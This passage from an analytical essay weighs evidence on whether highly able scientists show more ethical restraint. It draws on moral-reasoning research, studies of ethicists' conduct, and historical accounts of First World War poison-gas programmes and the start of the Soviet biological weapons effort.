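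In the original scoring, the four questions a person ranks highest earn four, three, two and one points, in that order. The P-score is the percentage of all points that go to postconventional questions. If someone ranks the question about social cooperation first, followed by those about upholding laws, family feeling and personal courage, only the first is postconventional, so the story scores four points out of ten, or 40 percent. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* describes a newer score, N2, which also counts how much lower a person rates the self-interested questions than the postconventional ones.

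Neither score depends on whether the person thinks Mustaq should steal, because the test measures which considerations people find important. In a similar dilemma about weapons, one physicist might refuse to build a bomb because no government should have such power over civilians, and another might build it because a just society has to be able to defend itself. Both could score highly because they appeal to principles beyond self-interest and obedience, so a high score is at best indirect evidence of ethical restraint.

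### From ability to moral reasoning

Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 18 studies with 6,992 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between DIT scores and academic ability. Half the studies measured ability by American college entrance tests or their equivalent, and the rest used grades, intelligence tests and similar measures. This correlation means that ability accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in moral reasoning. The results varied a lot between studies.

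Part of the relationship may come from the DIT itself, which requires the reading level of a twelve- or thirteen-year-old and presents abstract arguments in a few words. In 1995 Sanders and colleagues argued that the DIT was just another measure of verbal ability. Rest's colleagues replied that its scores predict behaviour and political opinions even after controlling for verbal ability. If they are right, a correlation of 0.24 is what one would expect between two different but related skills.

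The relationship with education is much stronger. According to Rest and colleagues, schooling accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in DIT scores in mixed samples, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.55 and 0.7. They also cite a review of a dozen studies in which students gained 0.8 of a standard deviation between their first and last years at college. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread. In a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)

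These figures support the disposition premise less than they appear to. The mixed samples ranged from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates, so they reveal little about differences among highly educated adults. If education is what matters, physicists should reason better than people who left school at sixteen, but no better than lawyers or economists who studied for as long. The highest scores in the early research came from professionals in philosophy and political science, and Rest used them to mark the top of the scale.

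More training does not always bring higher scores either. In *Differences in moral reasoning among medical graduates, graduates with other degrees*, the median P-score rose from 16.6 among people with only primary schooling to 30 among those with a bachelor's degree, but was 26.7 among those with postgraduate degrees. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* followed medical students and found that they moved back from postconventional reasoning towards maintaining norms once they entered the clinical part of the course. This may be because students on a hospital ward have to learn a hierarchy and its rules quickly, as young engineers in a weapons laboratory do.

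Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, reviewed more than eighty years of research on unusually clever children and found contradictory results and many weak methods. For example, researchers often treated children as intelligent because they were in a gifted programme, without saying how the programme had chosen them. Some studies found that gifted adolescents scored well above their peers on the DIT. But Beißert and Hasselhorn's *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, a study of 129 German children aged six to eight, found no correlation between intelligence and moral reasoning. It used everyday wrongs such as stealing another child's sweets, which may be a better test for that age than Heinz's dilemma. The Finnish researcher Kirsi Tirri has studied pupils who compete in mathematics, physics and chemistry olympiads, probably the closest group in this literature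 to future frontier builders. She concluded that high intellectual ability does not predict mature moral judgement.

Researchers also dispute whether the DIT measures maturity at all. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues argued that differences among adults on the test reflect political ideology, and they showed that conservative students could raise their scores by answering as a left-wing radical would. Rest and colleagues accept that scores correlate with political attitudes, typically at 0.4 to 0.6, but maintain that the two are distinct. Later evidence is more favorable to their view, since Corcoran and colleagues found an average correlation with political orientation of only -0.07 across 14 studies and 12,814 people.

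*To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of high-stakes moral decisions, identifies a more serious limitation for this question. It found ample evidence that the DIT is reliable, but also found that a test built to track moral development is less useful for distinguishing between morally mature people. Frontier builders are almost all educated adults. If two of them disagree about a weapon, the explanation may have nothing to do with how far their moral reasoning has developed.

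### From moral reasoning to behaviour

*Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) provides the most comprehensive evidence that moral reasoning affects behaviour. It combined 151 studies from 71 years of research and divided behaviour into four kinds: altruism, honesty, resistance to conformity, and real-life actions. People with more developed moral reasoning tended to behave better in all four. The correlation was slightly above 0.2 for every kind except honesty, where it was lower. Age, sex and research method made no difference.

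Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo regard this as a medium effect that nobody should dismiss, and conclude that promoting moral reasoning is a sound way to improve behaviour. They seem right not to dismiss the effect, because the correlation is consistent and resistance to conformity is closer to refusing an order than anything else psychologists routinely measure. But a correlation can't show that teaching people to reason better would make them behave better, because reasoning and behaviour might both depend on something else, such as a careful upbringing.

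Of the four kinds of behaviour, honesty is the one moral reasoning predicts least well. This is a problem for Snow and Bronowski, whose case for scientists' restraint rested largely on scientists' honesty.

In two experiments reported in *The Effects of Level of Moral Reasoning on Consistency Between Moral Attitudes* (1983), researchers recorded people's opinions on the legal status of abortion and later gave them a chance to argue publicly for their opinion or sign a petition that agreed with it. People with higher DIT scores were more likely to act in line with their opinions, which suggests one way reasoning might influence conduct. This gives the persistence premise some support, since a scientist who objects to a weapon and reasons well should be more likely to act on the objection. But a scientist who reasons well and sincerely believes the weapon is necessary should also be more likely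 to build it.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are probably the closest laboratory equivalent to harmful work. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Kohlberg interviewed students who had taken part in an early version, and reported that those at the highest stage of moral reasoning were much more likely to stop giving shocks. This is more direct evidence of a link between moral reasoning and conduct than most of the later research provides. But the group was very small, and the students could leave without losing anything except the experimenter's approval.

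What people say about a dilemma can also differ from what they do when it seems real. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing several people is to push a man into its path. According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, most people who read the story reject pushing him on principle, but most who face the choice in a simulation push him to save the larger number. People who score well on written dilemmas may therefore act better or worse than they expect.

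If ability improved conduct only by improving moral reasoning, the correlation between ability and conduct would be roughly the product of the other two correlations, 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.05, which is very small. Ability could also improve conduct in other ways, for instance if abler people foresee harm better or have more to lose. But it could worsen conduct if able people are more ambitious or better at finding excuses. Finding the overall effect requires looking at conduct directly.

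### Whether expertise in ethics changes conduct

If any kind of expertise improved people's behaviour, it would most likely be expertise in ethics. The American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a long series of studies of ethics professors. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they set out several possible outcomes: studying ethics might help people discover what is right and then do it, have no effect, lead people to moral truths that they then ignore, or even make them behave worse by giving them better excuses.

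In early 2009 Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a survey to 980 professors in five American states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields, and 167 professors from other departments. The survey asked the professors first how good or bad certain actions were, and then about their own behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some of the answers because they already had public voting records and had sent professors emails that appeared to come from students.

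The gap between opinion and behaviour was clearest on eating meat. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But ethicists were only slightly less likely than professors outside philosophy to report eating such meat at their last evening meal (37 percent against 45 percent), and other philosophers were the least likely (33 percent).

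*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combines these results with the pair's other measurements, for a total of 18 comparisons. Ethicists answered 62 percent of the emails, other philosophers 59 percent and other professors 58 percent. Ethicists were no more likely to vote, give blood or pay their conference fees. Audiences at ethics talks left behind as many cups as other audiences. Of the books off the shelf in university libraries, 8.5 percent of ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7 percent of other philosophy books.

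When 17 of the measures were merged, giving about 18,000 observations, ethicists did the wrong thing 20.8 percent of the time and other philosophers 21.1 percent. The correlation between being an ethicist and misbehaving was 0.004, and the sample was large enough to make a difference of more than about two percentage points unlikely. The correlation between what people thought right and what they did was also similar across groups, at 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors in other fields, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

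These are mostly small matters of courtesy and civic duty, and some are debatable as moral tests. Conference manners and emails count heavily in the merged figure because those studies had the most observations, but when Schwitzgebel and Rust weighted every measure equally, the result was much the same. Other researchers have since repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and in China, and also found that ethicists mostly behave like their colleagues, with vegetarianism as a partial exception.

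This result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.2 between moral reasoning and behaviour, because the comparisons are different. The 151 studies included people at very different levels of development, while Schwitzgebel and Rust compared professors with other professors, nearly all of whom probably reason at a high level. Their result is therefore more relevant to frontier builders, who are also a narrow and highly educated group. Philosophers were among the top scorers on the DIT, yet those who specialise in ethics don't behave noticeably better than chemists or historians.

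A single survey can't detect whether ethicists started out worse than their colleagues and reached the average through study. More importantly for this question, the authors acknowledge that they had not examined whether ethicists are more likely to "resist the call of false ideology and authority". A scientist in a weapons programme may have to do that, and it has little in common with returning library books.

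### Intelligence, cooperation and crime

The evidence most favourable to the claim relates intelligence directly to conduct, leaving out moral reasoning. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than ten thousand American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. They found that the more intelligent children were more honest. They also found that honesty depended heavily on the situation, so a child who cheated on a test might be honest about money.

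Albert Wiggam used these results in 1941 to argue that intelligence and character go together. He thought brilliant children choose the right conduct because they can see that it promises the best consequences. If he meant consequences for the child, this reason is self-interested, and it would no longer apply in any setting that rewards harmful behaviour. Fair and Fasko are sceptical of Wiggam's article for other reasons, mainly that he reports nothing about how reliable the tests of character were.

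Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) studied 700,514 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test at conscription, and checked whether they had ever been convicted of a violent crime. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction, with a standardised association of -0.19. The association fell to -0.10 when the researchers compared full brothers, so part of it probably reflects the men's families. Even so, it is large enough to matter across a whole population.

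Experiments with money have similar results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can gain a little by cheating the other in a round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Garett Jones (2008) compared such experiments at American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average entrance test score. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped people by intelligence and had them play repeatedly. The more intelligent groups learned to cooperate, while the less intelligent ones often did not. This difference appeared mainly when a player had to give up a short-term gain for a larger one later.

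These findings make Amodei's claim about lone attackers more plausible. They offer much less support for the argument from character. Weapons work for a government is legal, so an aversion to crime is no reason to refuse it. In the experiments, people also cooperate with a partner who can return the favour. Intelligent people who trust each other and can postpone rewards would make an excellent weapons team, and the eventual victims would have no part in that cooperation.

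### Misconduct and training among scientists and engineers

Surveys of misconduct provide evidence about scientists specifically, although they rarely cover harm to the public. For *Scientists Behaving Badly* (2005), Brian Martinson, Melissa Anderson and Raymond de Vries asked 3,247 American scientists about their own behaviour. The same people were used in the study of scientific norms mentioned earlier. Only 0.3 percent admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years, but a third admitted to at least one of ten serious types of misbehaviour. About 15 percent said they had changed a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder.

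Other surveys give different figures, partly because their methods differ. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, received 7,291 replies to 31,206 questionnaires, and 0.2 to 0.3 percent of respondents admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used a technique that hides each person's answer even from the researchers. About 4 percent of Dutch academics admitted to fabricating data and about 4 percent to falsifying it, and just over half said they frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice.

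According to *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, three meta-analyses found that 2 to 3 percent of researchers admit to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14 to 30 percent say they have seen colleagues do it. The admissions are probably too low, though the gap doesn't prove it, because several people can witness the same offence.

These figures show that scientists' conduct worsens under ordinary pressures. Dutch respondents who felt more pressure to publish reported more questionable practices. Those who subscribed to scientific norms reported less misconduct, as did those who thought reviewers would probably detect it. This fits Merton's view that scrutiny produces some of the good conduct people credit to character. Still, it would be unfair to conclude that scientists are dishonest, since hardly any of them invent data and nobody has put the same questions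 to a matched group of accountants or civil servants.

Personality also seems to matter. Alison Antes and colleagues (2007) gave graduate students in the sciences realistic research dilemmas and personality questionnaires. Narcissistic and cynical students consistently made less ethical decisions, and these traits predicted decisions better than general traits such as conscientiousness. So character varies even among people able enough to train as scientists. To assess the argument from character, though, we would need to know whether narcissism and cynicism become less common towards the top of a field. Narcissism may instead help people get there.

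If scientific training formed character, as Bronowski believed, students should become more concerned about the public during it. The sociologist Erin Cech tested something close to this in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). She followed more than three hundred engineering students at four American colleges from their first year until after graduation. At intervals they rated the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness. All four ratings fell during the degree and did not recover when the students started work.

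Cech attributes the decline to a culture that treats public welfare as separate from real engineering, so students learn to leave such concerns out when they define a problem. The result is important because, unlike most of the research described here, her study followed the same people over time. But four colleges are a small sample, students in other subjects may also lose some of their idealism, and rating a concern as less important is different from acting against it. Still, the change was the opposite of what Bronowski's argument predicts.

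Tests may not help much to identify which students will take such concerns seriously. *Comparing First-Year Engineering Student Conceptions of Ethical Decision-Making* gave first-year students the DIT and another test designed for engineers, and asked them to draw a map of everything they associated with ethical decisions. Students with higher scores did not draw richer maps. If two measures of ethical thinking in the same student are this weakly related, neither will probably predict what that student will do years later, when they have financial obligations and a security clearance.

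### What a correlation of 0.2 would buy

Suppose mastery and ethical restraint have a correlation of 0.2, which is a generous assumption, and both follow a bell curve. If people refuse a harmful job only when their restraint is at least one standard deviation above average, about 16 percent of people overall would refuse.

People in the top tenth for mastery average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for mastery. Since the correlation between mastery and restraint is 0.2, their average restraint is 0.2 × 1.75, or 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. The bar for refusing is 1 standard deviation above the population's average restraint, so it is only 0.65 above theirs. Their restraint varies almost as much as other people's, with a standard deviation of about 0.98, so about 25 percent of them clear the bar.

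The ablest people would be about one and a half times as likely to refuse as people in general, but three quarters of them would still take the job. A state that needed a hundred specialists from a thousand such people could choose from about 750. The correlation between ability and refusal would have to be above 0.9 to leave the state with too few specialists, and psychologists almost never find correlations that high between a trait and a single action.

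The result also depends on how hard it is to refuse. The table shows the share of the top tenth in mastery who would refuse under four correlations, first with the threshold for refusing set at one standard deviation above average, and then at two for a much harder refusal.

| Correlation between mastery and restraint | Refuse if the bar is one standard deviation | Refuse if the bar is two standard deviations |
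|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 10% |

The figure in the 0.05 row is the correlation between ability and moral reasoning multiplied by the correlation between moral reasoning and behaviour. If that figure is right, mastery makes almost no difference to restraint.

A defender of the disposition premise could argue that these correlations are too low because the measurements are poor. A single act, such as answering an email, is a noisy indicator of character, and noise weakens correlations. With a perfect measure of restraint, 0.2 might become 0.35 or so. This is a reasonable point about character, but it applies less to weapons projects, which depend on whether people accept or refuse one particular offer. That decision is subject to the same noise, including who asks, what else is happening in the person's life and whether the offer comes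 in wartime.

The larger uncertainty is that almost none of this research observed anyone refusing harmful work at serious personal sacrifice. The professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's studies could give blood in an afternoon. Milgram's volunteers could leave and never see the experimenter again, and the Swedish conscripts had selfish reasons to avoid a conviction. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that offered people careers in nerve gas to see who refused. So nobody knows whether the bar belongs at one standard deviation, at two or somewhere else, or whether mastery and restraint correlate at all when people's careers depend on what they choose. The available evidence about such choices comes from people who faced them in programmes that needed their skills and could reward those who agreed.

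## The chemists and physicists who made poison gas

Chemists and physicists faced such a choice in the First World War, when several armies needed experts to develop poison gas. Some of those who helped had won a Nobel Prize or later won one, so their record tests the disposition premise among the most talented scientists.

### Fritz Haber and the attack at Ypres

By 1914 Fritz Haber was famous for working out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, a discovery that now helps feed about half the world. He also headed Berlin's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for physical chemistry, which had opened in 1912. When war broke out he volunteered at once, and he wrote to a Swedish colleague that Germans saw it as their "ethical duty" to use all their strength to defeat their enemies.

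*From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) describes how Haber's staff moved towards poison gas in stages. They first looked for substitutes for materials that the British blockade had made scarce. Then they worked on irritants for shells. In December 1914 an explosion during this work killed the chemist Otto Sackur, and a colleague lost his right hand. Research on poison gas began within months. Since each task led to the next, the staff may never have faced a single clear decision.

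The German army had tried irritants with little success, and Erich von Falkenhayn, its chief of staff, now wanted something lethal. Fritz Haber proposed chlorine. He joined the staff of the new gas troops and persuaded the army to give many of their officer posts to scientists. Early in April 1915 he was badly hurt in a trial release, but he carried on.

On 22 April 1915, after the wind had forced seven postponements, German troops released chlorine towards the French and British lines near Ypres in Belgium. The gas reportedly killed about a thousand men and injured about five thousand, though some recent estimates are lower. Soldiers fled in panic, but the German commanders, who had doubted the weapon, had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap. According to the historian Ulf Schmidt in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), Haber complained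 that Germany would have won if the army had launched a full offensive instead of an experiment.

Haber then turned his institute over to research on new poison gases and protection against them. It had fewer than 20 employees in 1914, according to Schummer's *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (2018). By September 1917 it had about 1,500, including some 150 scientists and engineers, and by the end of the war about 2,000. In all, roughly 1,000 German scientists worked on chemical warfare, most of them in industry.

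Friedrich and James write that the institute converted to military research "without noticeable resistance". They add that few of its wartime papers survive, so some private objections may have left no trace. The surviving complaints were mostly about resources. The physicist Lise Meitner, who worked next door, said that Haber's people treated her institute "like conquered territory" and took whatever they liked.

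### The Nobel laureates who took part

Ten past or future Nobel laureates had a part in the German, French or Austrian programmes.

| Scientist | Nobel Prize | Part in chemical warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Fischer | Chemistry, 1902 | Advised the German government on war chemistry and sat on the scientific board of Haber's institute |
| Victor Grignard | Chemistry, 1912 | Led much of the scientific innovation in the French programme |
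| Richard Willstätter | Chemistry, 1915 | Developed filters for German gas masks |
| Fritz Haber | Chemistry, 1918 | Proposed chlorine, supervised attacks and directed German research |
| Walther Nernst | Chemistry, 1920 | Worked on irritant shells in 1914 and later advised Haber's institute |
| Fritz Pregl | Chemistry, 1923 | Was a leading figure in the Austrian programme |
| James Franck | Physics, 1925 | Served with the gas troops at Ypres and tested masks on himself |
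| Gustav Hertz | Physics, 1925 | Served with the gas troops at Ypres |
| Heinrich Wieland | Chemistry, 1927 | Headed a department at Haber's institute that worked on new poisons |
| Otto Hahn | Chemistry, 1944 | Served with the gas troops at Ypres and tested masks on himself |

These men played different roles. Willstätter's filters saved lives, although Schummer points out that masks also let attacking troops advance into ground they had just poisoned. Franck and Hahn breathed poison in test chambers to protect other soldiers, which took courage and some concern for others. Taking part also did not determine what a man would do later, since Franck opposed using the atomic bomb on Japan in 1945.

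The table lists only people who took part, so it can't give a refusal rate, but it does show that such work was not rare among scientists of this rank. Szöllösi-Janze (2017), in *The Scientist as Expert*, names six eminent recruits to the gas troops and only one man who refused. She writes that the recruits readily exchanged the boredom of the trenches for the excitement of a new kind of warfare. For a young physicist already in uniform, the alternative to gas work was often ordinary soldiering, so he had selfish reasons to accept.

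The chemists can be compared with German army officers, who lacked their scientific mastery. Friedrich and James report that many high-ranking officers openly detested chemical weapons at first, whereas Haber's institute took up war work with little sign of protest. Szöllösi-Janze likewise describes most military leaders as hesitant or dismissive until Haber won them over. If scientific mastery led to restraint, we would expect the chemists to have urged restraint on the officers.

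The comparison between officers and scientists is rough. Some officers doubted that gas would work, which isn't restraint. Others thought it unchivalrous, but it is hard to know whether they worried about the victims or their own honour. They also dropped their scruples once the weapon seemed useful, and two generals in Flanders had supported it from the start. Still, this is one of the few cases in which scientists and non-scientists considered the same weapon at the same time, and the scientists showed less restraint.

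### Britain, France and the United States

It would be easy to blame all this on German militarism, but Germany's enemies found their chemists just as willing.

In Britain the hesitation came from politicians. When his commander asked for gas, Lord Kitchener, the war minister, replied that he must consult the government before Britain sank to the German level. He sent two civilian scientists, the physiologist John Haldane and the chemist Herbert Baker, to France to identify the gas the Germans had used. When Baker came back, Kitchener told him to "do his damnedest" to help Britain retaliate. British troops used gas at Loos that September. The following year the government opened a research station at Porton Down in southern England, and it had more than 900 staff by 1918.

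The physiologist Joseph Barcroft led Porton's research on the effects of gas. He came from a Quaker family, and Quakers traditionally reject all war, but Schmidt reports that Barcroft felt he had to contribute after the German attack. William Pope, a professor of chemistry at Cambridge, became known in the programme for his work on mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs.

France had even less debate. Olivier Lepick, in another chapter of the collection by Friedrich and colleagues, finds that French leaders agreed within 48 hours of Ypres to retaliate, and nobody in the government opposed it. The army called in a leading Paris chemist the day after the attack. Another chemist, Charles Moureu, later directed the offensive programme alongside Grignard's work. In the United States, the young chemist James Conant worked on gas and later advised the government on nuclear weapons.

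These scientists had an excuse that Haber lacked, because they were responding to an attack. Someone who would never have introduced poison gas might have felt obliged to match it once his own side's soldiers were dying from it. (Haber claimed a similar excuse, since French troops had fired irritant grenades in August 1914, but these had little effect.) The Allied record is therefore weaker evidence against the disposition premise than the German one. It does suggest that a scientist's restraint may depend heavily on what the enemy has just done, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on that restraint in an arms race.

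### How Haber justified his work

Haber never expressed regret about poison gas. He defended it with several arguments, most of which are among the thirteen common excuses for weapons research that Schummer lists and rejects.

One justification was that gas was humane. During the war, Haber said it would save lives by bringing a quick victory. When that didn't happen, he argued that gas killed a smaller share of its victims than shells did. Benedict Crowell, the American official in charge of munitions, wrote in 1919 that only 3 or 4 percent of gas casualties died when armies had masks and other protection, and called gas one of the most humane weapons.

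The figures are less clear than Crowell implies. Friedrich and James cite a count of about 90,000 killed and 1.3 million injured by gas in the whole war, which would mean that 6 or 7 percent of casualties died. Schummer gives estimates of 300,000 killed and a million injured, which would raise the death rate to 23 percent, but he warns that neither number is reliable because many shells contained both explosive and poison, and some victims died years later. His main objection is that a new weapon adds a way of killing people without removing any of the old ones. This seems right about the First World War, in which armies used gas alongside artillery and fought on for three and a half years after Ypres.

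Haber also said that the law was none of his business. Conventions signed at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had banned shells designed to spread harmful gases, and poisoned weapons in general. He told a parliamentary inquiry in the 1920s that Falkenhayn had been responsible for any breach. Yet he also gave the inquiry a detailed argument that German gas attacks had been legal, because they used either no shells or shells that also contained explosives.

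Schummer replies that whoever creates a weapon shares responsibility for the uses they could foresee, even if someone else gives the order. This principle is sound, but it is harder to apply to more remote uses. Haber later set up a programme of pest control with poison gas, and scientists in its network developed Zyklon B, which the Nazis used to murder people in extermination camps. He could hardly have foreseen that. But he knew how the gas would be used at Ypres, because he was there to supervise the attack.

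Haber's best-known defence was duty to his country. He liked to say that a scientist belongs to mankind in peacetime and to the fatherland in war. Schummer answers that moral rules must be impartial, so a duty to one's own nation cannot be a moral duty. That argument is too hasty, because many people believe they have real obligations to their families and fellow citizens that they don't have to strangers. A better reply is that Pope owed Britain the same duty Haber owed Germany. If that duty permits gas research, it permits it on every side, and the result is the arms race that followed, which gave neither side a lasting advantage.

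Haber's conduct after the war also makes this defence hard to accept, because the wartime duty in his maxim no longer applied. The peace treaty banned Germany from having chemical weapons, but Germany began a secret programme in 1919 under Haber's guidance, according to Friedrich's *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty*. Szöllösi-Janze describes how he moved part of his institute's work to an agricultural research body, where military money paid for gas research disguised as pest control.

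She doubts that patriotism was ever Haber's main motive, because nearly all German scientists shared it and few did as much as he did. She gives more weight to power and to a fascination with technical solutions. Haber compared ordinary warfare to draughts and gas warfare to chess. Looking back in 1933, he said, "I was one of the mightiest men in Germany." On this reading, the war gave a brilliant and ambitious man the hardest problem and the highest position of his life. For the persistence premise to hold, restraint has to survive both pressures.

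Two other excuses that Schummer discusses matter for the argument from character. Some weapons researchers have said that they were forced to take part, but Schummer knows of no modern case of forced research. If he is right, most gas scientists had a real choice, although refusing could harm a career. Others have said that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Schummer compares them to a thief who robs an unconscious man because the next passer-by would have done it. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that being replaceable removes the blame, but it doesn't affect the effect premise, because the man still loses his money if the first passer-by walks on and the second one robs him.

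### The objection to mustard gas

In 1917 Haber told General Erich Ludendorff, who by then largely directed the German war effort, that he opposed using mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year. Haber's own institute had helped to develop the gas, but he expected the Allies to learn to make it within that year, and warned that Germany's position would then become "hopeless". The army used it anyway in July 1917. France began production in July 1918, almost exactly when he had predicted.

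This was voice, and it would have spared many soldiers terrible injuries if the army had listened. But Haber feared harm to Germany, so it wasn't ethical restraint. He had no objection to using mustard gas if it would win the war quickly. A commander might still prefer an adviser like this to a more scrupulous one who understood the enemy less well, since prudence can also protect victims, though only while the enemy can retaliate. Haber knew the most about the weapon, and the army had every reason to trust him, yet he could not stop its use once it existed.

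Haber could act on principle. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered him to dismiss his Jewish staff. He tried to find them posts abroad and then resigned, writing that he chose colleagues only for their ability and character. He died in exile nine months later. He had given up his institute for what Merton called universalism, one of the central values of science, but nothing suggests that this value ever made him hesitate over poison gas.

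### The few who objected

Max Born, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, is the only person Szöllösi-Janze names as having refused gas work. He turned down every offer to join it and developed radio equipment for aircraft instead. The evidence is his memoir, which he wrote long afterwards, when having refused was something to be proud of. But he was describing a choice he had actually faced, and there is no obvious reason to doubt him. He kept working for the army, so he objected to the weapon and not to the war. His case shows that a German scientist could refuse gas work and still find other war work.

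Hermann Staudinger, another future laureate, objected in public. Schummer names him first among the scientists who questioned their colleagues' part in chemical warfare during and after the war. Staudinger was a German chemist with a professorship in neutral Zurich, where it was easier for him to speak because he was free of military orders and did not depend on Haber's goodwill. He still risked being called a traitor at home. His example suggests that dissent depends on a person's position as well as on character.

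Some people who might have objected apparently didn't. Albert Einstein was a pacifist and had an office in Haber's institute early in the war. Friedrich and James find no record that he ever criticised his friend's gas work, although he must have known about it.

The most famous supposed dissenter is Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, a chemist who in 1900 became the first woman to earn a doctorate at the University of Breslau. She took her own life in the night after a party on 1 May 1915 at which Haber celebrated Ypres and his promotion to captain. A popular 1993 biography by Gerit von Leitner presented her death as a protest against chemical weapons, and plays and films have repeated the story.

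In a 2017 collection, Bretislav Friedrich and Dieter Hoffmann examine the evidence on whether Fritz Haber's work on poison gas contributed to the suicide of his wife, Clara Immerwahr. A cousin recalled that shortly before her death she had described the gruesome effects of gas she had seen in animal tests. James Franck thought her husband's gas work had surely played a part. But both men were speaking more than forty years later. The remark attributed to her, that gas was a perversion of science, first appears in a 1967 book that gives no source.

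Letters from the time suggest that her death had to do with her marriage. Within days of it, Lise Meitner and Otto Hahn's wife Edith each wrote that she had been unhappy and that Haber had neglected her. In January 1915 she had told Setsuro Tamaru, a former colleague of Haber's who called himself a kind of pacifist, that she knew too little about foreign affairs to respond to his letter. The head of her son's school recalled that she had come to tell him about the success at Ypres.

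Friedrich and Hoffmann conclude that a combination of misfortunes probably led to her death, including the loss of two close friends and the horrors of the war. Friedrich works at the institute now named after Haber, so his scepticism may call for some care, but he and Hoffmann present the testimony on both sides. Wartime censorship could also explain her cautious letter to Tamaru. The evidence doesn't establish whether she opposed gas warfare or accepted it. She had no post in the programme to refuse, so even a clear protest from her would have been little evidence of how its scientists behaved.

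### How the profession treated them afterwards

The victorious powers put Haber, Fischer and Nernst on a list of 895 alleged war criminals. They later removed Haber's name, and Germany never handed anyone over. Late in 1919 Haber learned that he had won the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ammonia. Friedrich notes that nobody mentioned gas during the proceedings. The British physicists William and Lawrence Bragg refused to share a stage with the German laureates, but their refusal may have had more to do with nationality than with weapons.

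Chemists were quick to honour one another. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, founded in 1919, chose Moureu as its first president and Pope as its second. Pope also received a knighthood for his gas work, and Conant became president of Harvard. When Haber needed refuge in 1933, Pope invited him to Cambridge. This kindness to a persecuted colleague was admirable, but it also suggests that neither man thought the other had done anything unforgivable.

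In 1952 Haber's institute took his name. The physicist Max von Laue and another scientist proposed the name, which according to Friedrich was partly a gesture against the Nazis, who had driven Haber out. Lasting criticism of his role in the gas war began only in 1968. According to a plaque now at the institute, the name recalls both the bright and the dark sides of his life. Schummer still objects because he thinks naming an institute after someone holds up the whole person as a model and teaches young chemists that discoveries can outweigh moral failures.

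A chemist looking at these careers in the 1930s would have found little sign that gas work damaged a reputation. Late in that decade, industrial chemists in Germany discovered the first nerve agents. Soon afterwards the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn started a research programme on chemical weapons, and in 1944 he discovered an even deadlier nerve agent.

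## Who joins: the Soviet biological weapons programme and self-selection

Max Born could refuse to work on poison gas because he knew what it was for and had other work to do. Many people expect choices like his to sort scientists by character, so that microbiology attracts people who want to cure diseases rather than people who don't mind spreading them. This sorting, called self-selection, is the reason people most often give for the disposition premise.

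Self-selection can happen twice, though, with opposite effects. If people become microbiologists to fight epidemics, microbiologists may be kinder than average. If the kindest of them then refuse to make weapons, those who agree will be less scrupulous than other microbiologists.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good case for studying both stages, because it recruited from medicine and public health. The virologist Victor Zhdanov initiated the World Health Organization's successful campaign to eradicate smallpox. In *Return to Obolensk*, the writer Wendy Orent describes discovering that he had also headed the council that set the weapons programme's aims. If a career spent protecting people from disease screened out those willing to work on biological weapons, Zhdanov would have been very unlikely to take that post.

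### How Yuri Ovchinnikov won support for the programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was achieving little. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later helped direct it, claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme probably declined because most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and because Soviet biology was in a terrible state.

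The agronomist Trofim Lysenko was largely responsible for the state of Soviet biology. He rejected genetics and, with support from Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev, kept it out of teaching and research for decades. Biologists who disagreed risked public humiliation or a prison camp. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences so they could keep working. Lysenko lost his power when Khrushchev fell in 1964, but many of his followers kept their posts, and few Soviet microbiologists understood the new molecular biology.

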